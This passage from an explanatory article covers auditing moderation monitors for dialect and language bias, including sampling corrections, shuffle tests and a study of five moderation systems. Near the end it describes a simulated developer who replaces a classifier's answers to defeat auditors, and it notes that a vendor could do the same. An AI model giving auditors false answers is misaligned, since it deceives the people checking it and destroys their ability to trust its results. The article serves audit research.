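But one person's utterances resemble one another, and the within-speaker correlation, ρ, measures how closely. It is 0 if a flag on one utterance gives no information about the same speaker's others, and 1 if the monitor always flags all of a speaker's utterances or none. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for samples that contain m items from each person or group. With a correlation of 0.2, it is

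design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1) = 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8

Dividing 1,000 by 4.8 gives an effective sample size of about 208, so the 1,000 utterances are only as informative as 208 from different people. The interval widens to about 4.9 points on either side.

More recordings of the same people barely help:

| Speakers | Utterances each | Total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |
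| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 |

The same problem can invalidate the paired test. Suppose 25 people each wrote 20 of the 500 harmless messages, and the changes in the monitor's decisions have a correlation of 0.2 within each writer's messages. As a rough correction, the auditor can divide McNemar's statistic by the design effect, which gives 16 / 4.8 = 3.3, and the 8-point gap is no longer significant. If 250 people wrote two messages each, the design effect is only 1.2, the statistic is 13.3, and the gap is still significant. Readers of the audit therefore need to know how many people wrote the messages.

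Many auditors calculate intervals with the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the test data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. For speech, they should draw whole speakers instead of single utterances. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated a comparison of two speech recognisers, with utterances in blocks of 30 and a correlation of 0.2 within each block. Their 95% intervals contained the true difference only 54% of the time when they drew single utterances, but 95% of the time when they drew whole blocks.

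### The best and worst of ten groups

Now suppose the auditor tests ten dialects, with 200 harmless messages in each, and reports the gap between the best-served and the worst-served. Suppose also that the monitor treats them all alike, with a true false positive rate of 10%. The measured rate for each dialect will still vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 2.1 points

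In ten such results, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.1 standard errors apart. The auditor should therefore expect a gap of about 6.5 points from a perfectly even-handed monitor. Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues give the same figure:

| Messages per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 2.4 points | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
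| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Small groups make such gaps larger still. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and compared its errors by language. The classifier falsely flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify and 4 of 46 harmless English clips, a gap of 7.97 percentage points. The difference was not significant, and one fewer false alert in the smaller group would have removed it.

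An ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because a best-minus-worst gap can never be negative and resampling adds more noise to rates that chance has already spread too far apart. In simulations of ten groups with a true gap of 10 points, Sabadin and colleagues found that the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true gap only 64% to 76% of the time.

They recommend shuffling instead. The auditor pools the results for all ten dialects, randomly reassigns them to groups of the original sizes, and records the gap. The average gap over thousands of shuffles is the gap to expect from chance, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the observed gap is 12 points and the shuffles average 6.5, the auditor should report both figures. Subtracting the shuffled average from the observed gap can overcorrect, because chance inflates the gap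 less when one dialect is truly far from the rest.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) uses the variance of the rates across all groups, so the result doesn't depend on just two of them. Chance adds the average squared standard error to this variance, so the auditor can subtract it. Here that is 2.1², or about 4.4. If the observed variance is 10.5, about 6 remains, which means the true rates have a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. An auditor who bootstraps this measure has to subtract the noise twice, because resampling adds its own. On a real income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, and the corrected one did not.

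If the error rate elsewhere is 10%, about 200 messages per dialect give an 80% chance of detecting one dialect whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher, according to Sabadin and colleagues. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 messages per dialect. Harmful messages need their own sample of 200 or 800 per dialect.

### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues applied these methods to five openly available moderation systems to find out whether the systems respond to what a message does or only to its words. They compared languages, not dialects, but auditors could test dialects the same way.

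The cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, which native-speaking experts wrote or checked. For each language, the researchers used between 882 and 973 contrast cases, which are harmless but share surface features with hate. Some quote a hateful statement to condemn it, some negate one, and some contain swearing aimed at nobody. Each language also had 138 to 145 cases of implicit hate, which express hatred without a slur, swear word or open insult. A system that searches for alarming words will tend to flag the contrast cases and miss the implicit hate.

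The researchers measured how well each system ranked implicit hate above the contrast cases. The score, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful case ranks higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard was the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. This averages accuracy on the hateful cases and accuracy on the harmless ones, so a person who is right about 95% of the hateful cases and 85% of the harmless ones scores 0.90. The keyword list gives no scores to rank, so the researchers measured its accuracy the same way as the speakers'.

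| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

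Five systems and eleven languages make 55 pairs. In 51 of them, the system was reliably worse than the annotators, by 6 to 55 points. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French. French annotators had called 55% of the harmless contrast cases hateful, so the French standard was low. The English standard was unusually high because HateCheck kept only cases on which most annotators agreed. Without English, the system was still reliably worse in 46 of 50 pairs.

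Across nine of the languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.65 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. In Arabic and Hindi, the larger model was hardly better than the smaller one. An operator who switches to a stronger monitor could therefore raise the average score and widen the gap between languages.

The table below gives the errors at the systems' usual settings, as percentages of harmless contrast cases flagged and of implicit hate missed.

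| Language | Keyword list: flagged | Keyword list: missed | Qwen3Guard, large: flagged | Qwen3Guard, large: missed | PolyGuard: flagged | PolyGuard: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 | 60.7 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| French | 21.1 | 73.6 | 30.3 | 12.1 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
| Arabic | 4.3 | 100.0 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.0 | 100.0 | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

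The keyword list raised no false alerts in Hindi, but it caught no hate either, because it matched nothing. Its Hindi words are in the Devanagari script, while the test cases, like much informal Hindi online, are in Latin letters. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language and missed more implicit hate. The script doesn't make detection impossible, since the toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the implicit hate in Hindi. A monitor that can't read a dialect's spelling could likewise look fair to its speakers if it were judged only on false positives.

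The researchers then compared the gaps between languages with those that shuffling produced:

| System and error | Observed gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, harmless flagged | 52.7 points | 8.5 points |
| Qwen3Guard, large, harmless flagged | 11.2 points | 11.6 points |
| Qwen3Guard, large, implicit hate missed | 68.6 points | 23.5 points |
| PolyGuard, harmless flagged | 12.3 points | 12.6 points |
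| PolyGuard, implicit hate missed | 39.3 points | 12.7 points |

Many test cases share a template, so the researchers shuffled whole templates, for the same reason that an auditor should sample whole speakers. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so the gaps expected by chance are much larger than they would be if the cases were independent.

The correction weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that Arabic is the language PolyGuard both over-flags most and protects least, leaving Hindi aside. The evidence on misses is good, since the gap in misses remains significant without Hindi. But PolyGuard's gap in flagged harmless cases is no larger than chance would produce, so Arabic's 69.0% may be the highest rate only by luck.

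The tests were also difficult for the guard models, which their developers built to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. A false positive rate of 60% on contrast cases is weak evidence of the rate on ordinary messages.

### The companies behind the tests

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq AB, which sells Tuteliq Detect. Sabadin is its founder and chief executive, Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. They disclose these ties and their interest in others adopting their view that monitors should detect harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. Tuteliq develops systems of that kind. The audit tested none of the company's products, so it gives no evidence that they would do better than the five systems that fell short. The test cases and code are public, so others can check the results.

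Tuzhykov's *SITO* did test a Tuteliq product, but the study also has ties to the company. ImproveIT Solutions, which Tuteliq had engaged to arrange the study, paid for it. Tuzhykov reports receiving no payment from Tuteliq, which saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors. The service flagged 88.6% of harmful English messages and 1.3% of harmless ones.

The study paired 238 English messages with Ukrainian translations. The service was right only in English on 4 pairs and only in Ukrainian on 7. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.55, so there is no sign of a difference between the languages, and the data rule out a gap of more than a few percentage points. However, the translations may differ from how Ukrainians write. The study also found no false positives in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, but it tested fewer than 50 harmless Surzhyk messages, so the true false-positive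 rate could be as high as 7.6%.

### Auditing from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) defines a black-box audit as one where the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough for the paired tests of harmless and harmful messages. Sending all 2,000 texts three times takes 6,000 queries, or 100 minutes at one per second. The queries would cost $2.40 at the $0.40 per 1,000 calls that Hartmann and colleagues list for Microsoft's service, and most of the audit's money would go to paying the native speakers.

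More queries can help an auditor more than deeper access to a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how accurately an auditor could estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 usually cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifiers' internal states cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor already sees. The classifiers were simple and the data artificial, but the same reasoning applies to a gap in false positive rates.

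If the monitor returns scores, the auditor can also tell whether the threshold is causing errors. On gambling messages, Tuteliq Detect's risk score separated harmful from harmless English cases perfectly, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A vendor can fix this by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

An outside auditor has to trust that the vendor's answers are real. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes replaced a classifier's answer with its answer to a different input. A detector given only the final decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to internal states helped considerably. A vendor that recognised an auditor's account could in principle do something similar, so sending test messages through an ordinary customer's account is safer.

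Some vendors sell only to institutions, and the companies that monitor prison calls appear to publish no error rates by dialect. In those cases the operator would have to run the test itself. Contracts can also limit what an auditor may publish. Tuteliq treats its service's responses as confidential, so Tuzhykov could not release the decisions on individual messages, and nobody else can recompute the paired test.

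### What needs the vendor's or the operator's data

The audit's rates of 18% and 10% come from messages chosen to resemble threats. Most of what students type is easier to classify, so these rates don't show how many false alerts a school will receive. To measure the rates in actual use, the school has to draw a random sample of its own traffic, including messages the monitor did not flag, and have people who know the dialect label the messages. It also has to record what staff did with each alert.

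Finding the cause of a gap often requires records of the steps before the final decision. Subasi and Chudziak examined such records for the TikTok classifier, which keeps only the first 64 word pieces from each clip's speech and on-screen text. The limit cut off more of a Vietnamese clip than of an English one because the software splits Vietnamese into more pieces. This difference was statistically significant because the comparison could use all 790 test clips. The final decisions had shown no significant gap, partly because the smallest group had only 12 harmless clips. The analysis needed only the model's logged decisions, the correct labels and the data passed between its parts, not its weights.

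Usually only the vendor can show whether the test messages were in the training data or who labelled the dialect examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to material such as training data, documentation and logs as "outside-the-box", and finds that developers still decide what access outsiders get to leading AI systems. A school district has some leverage before it buys a monitor, because it can make access to these records a condition of the contract.
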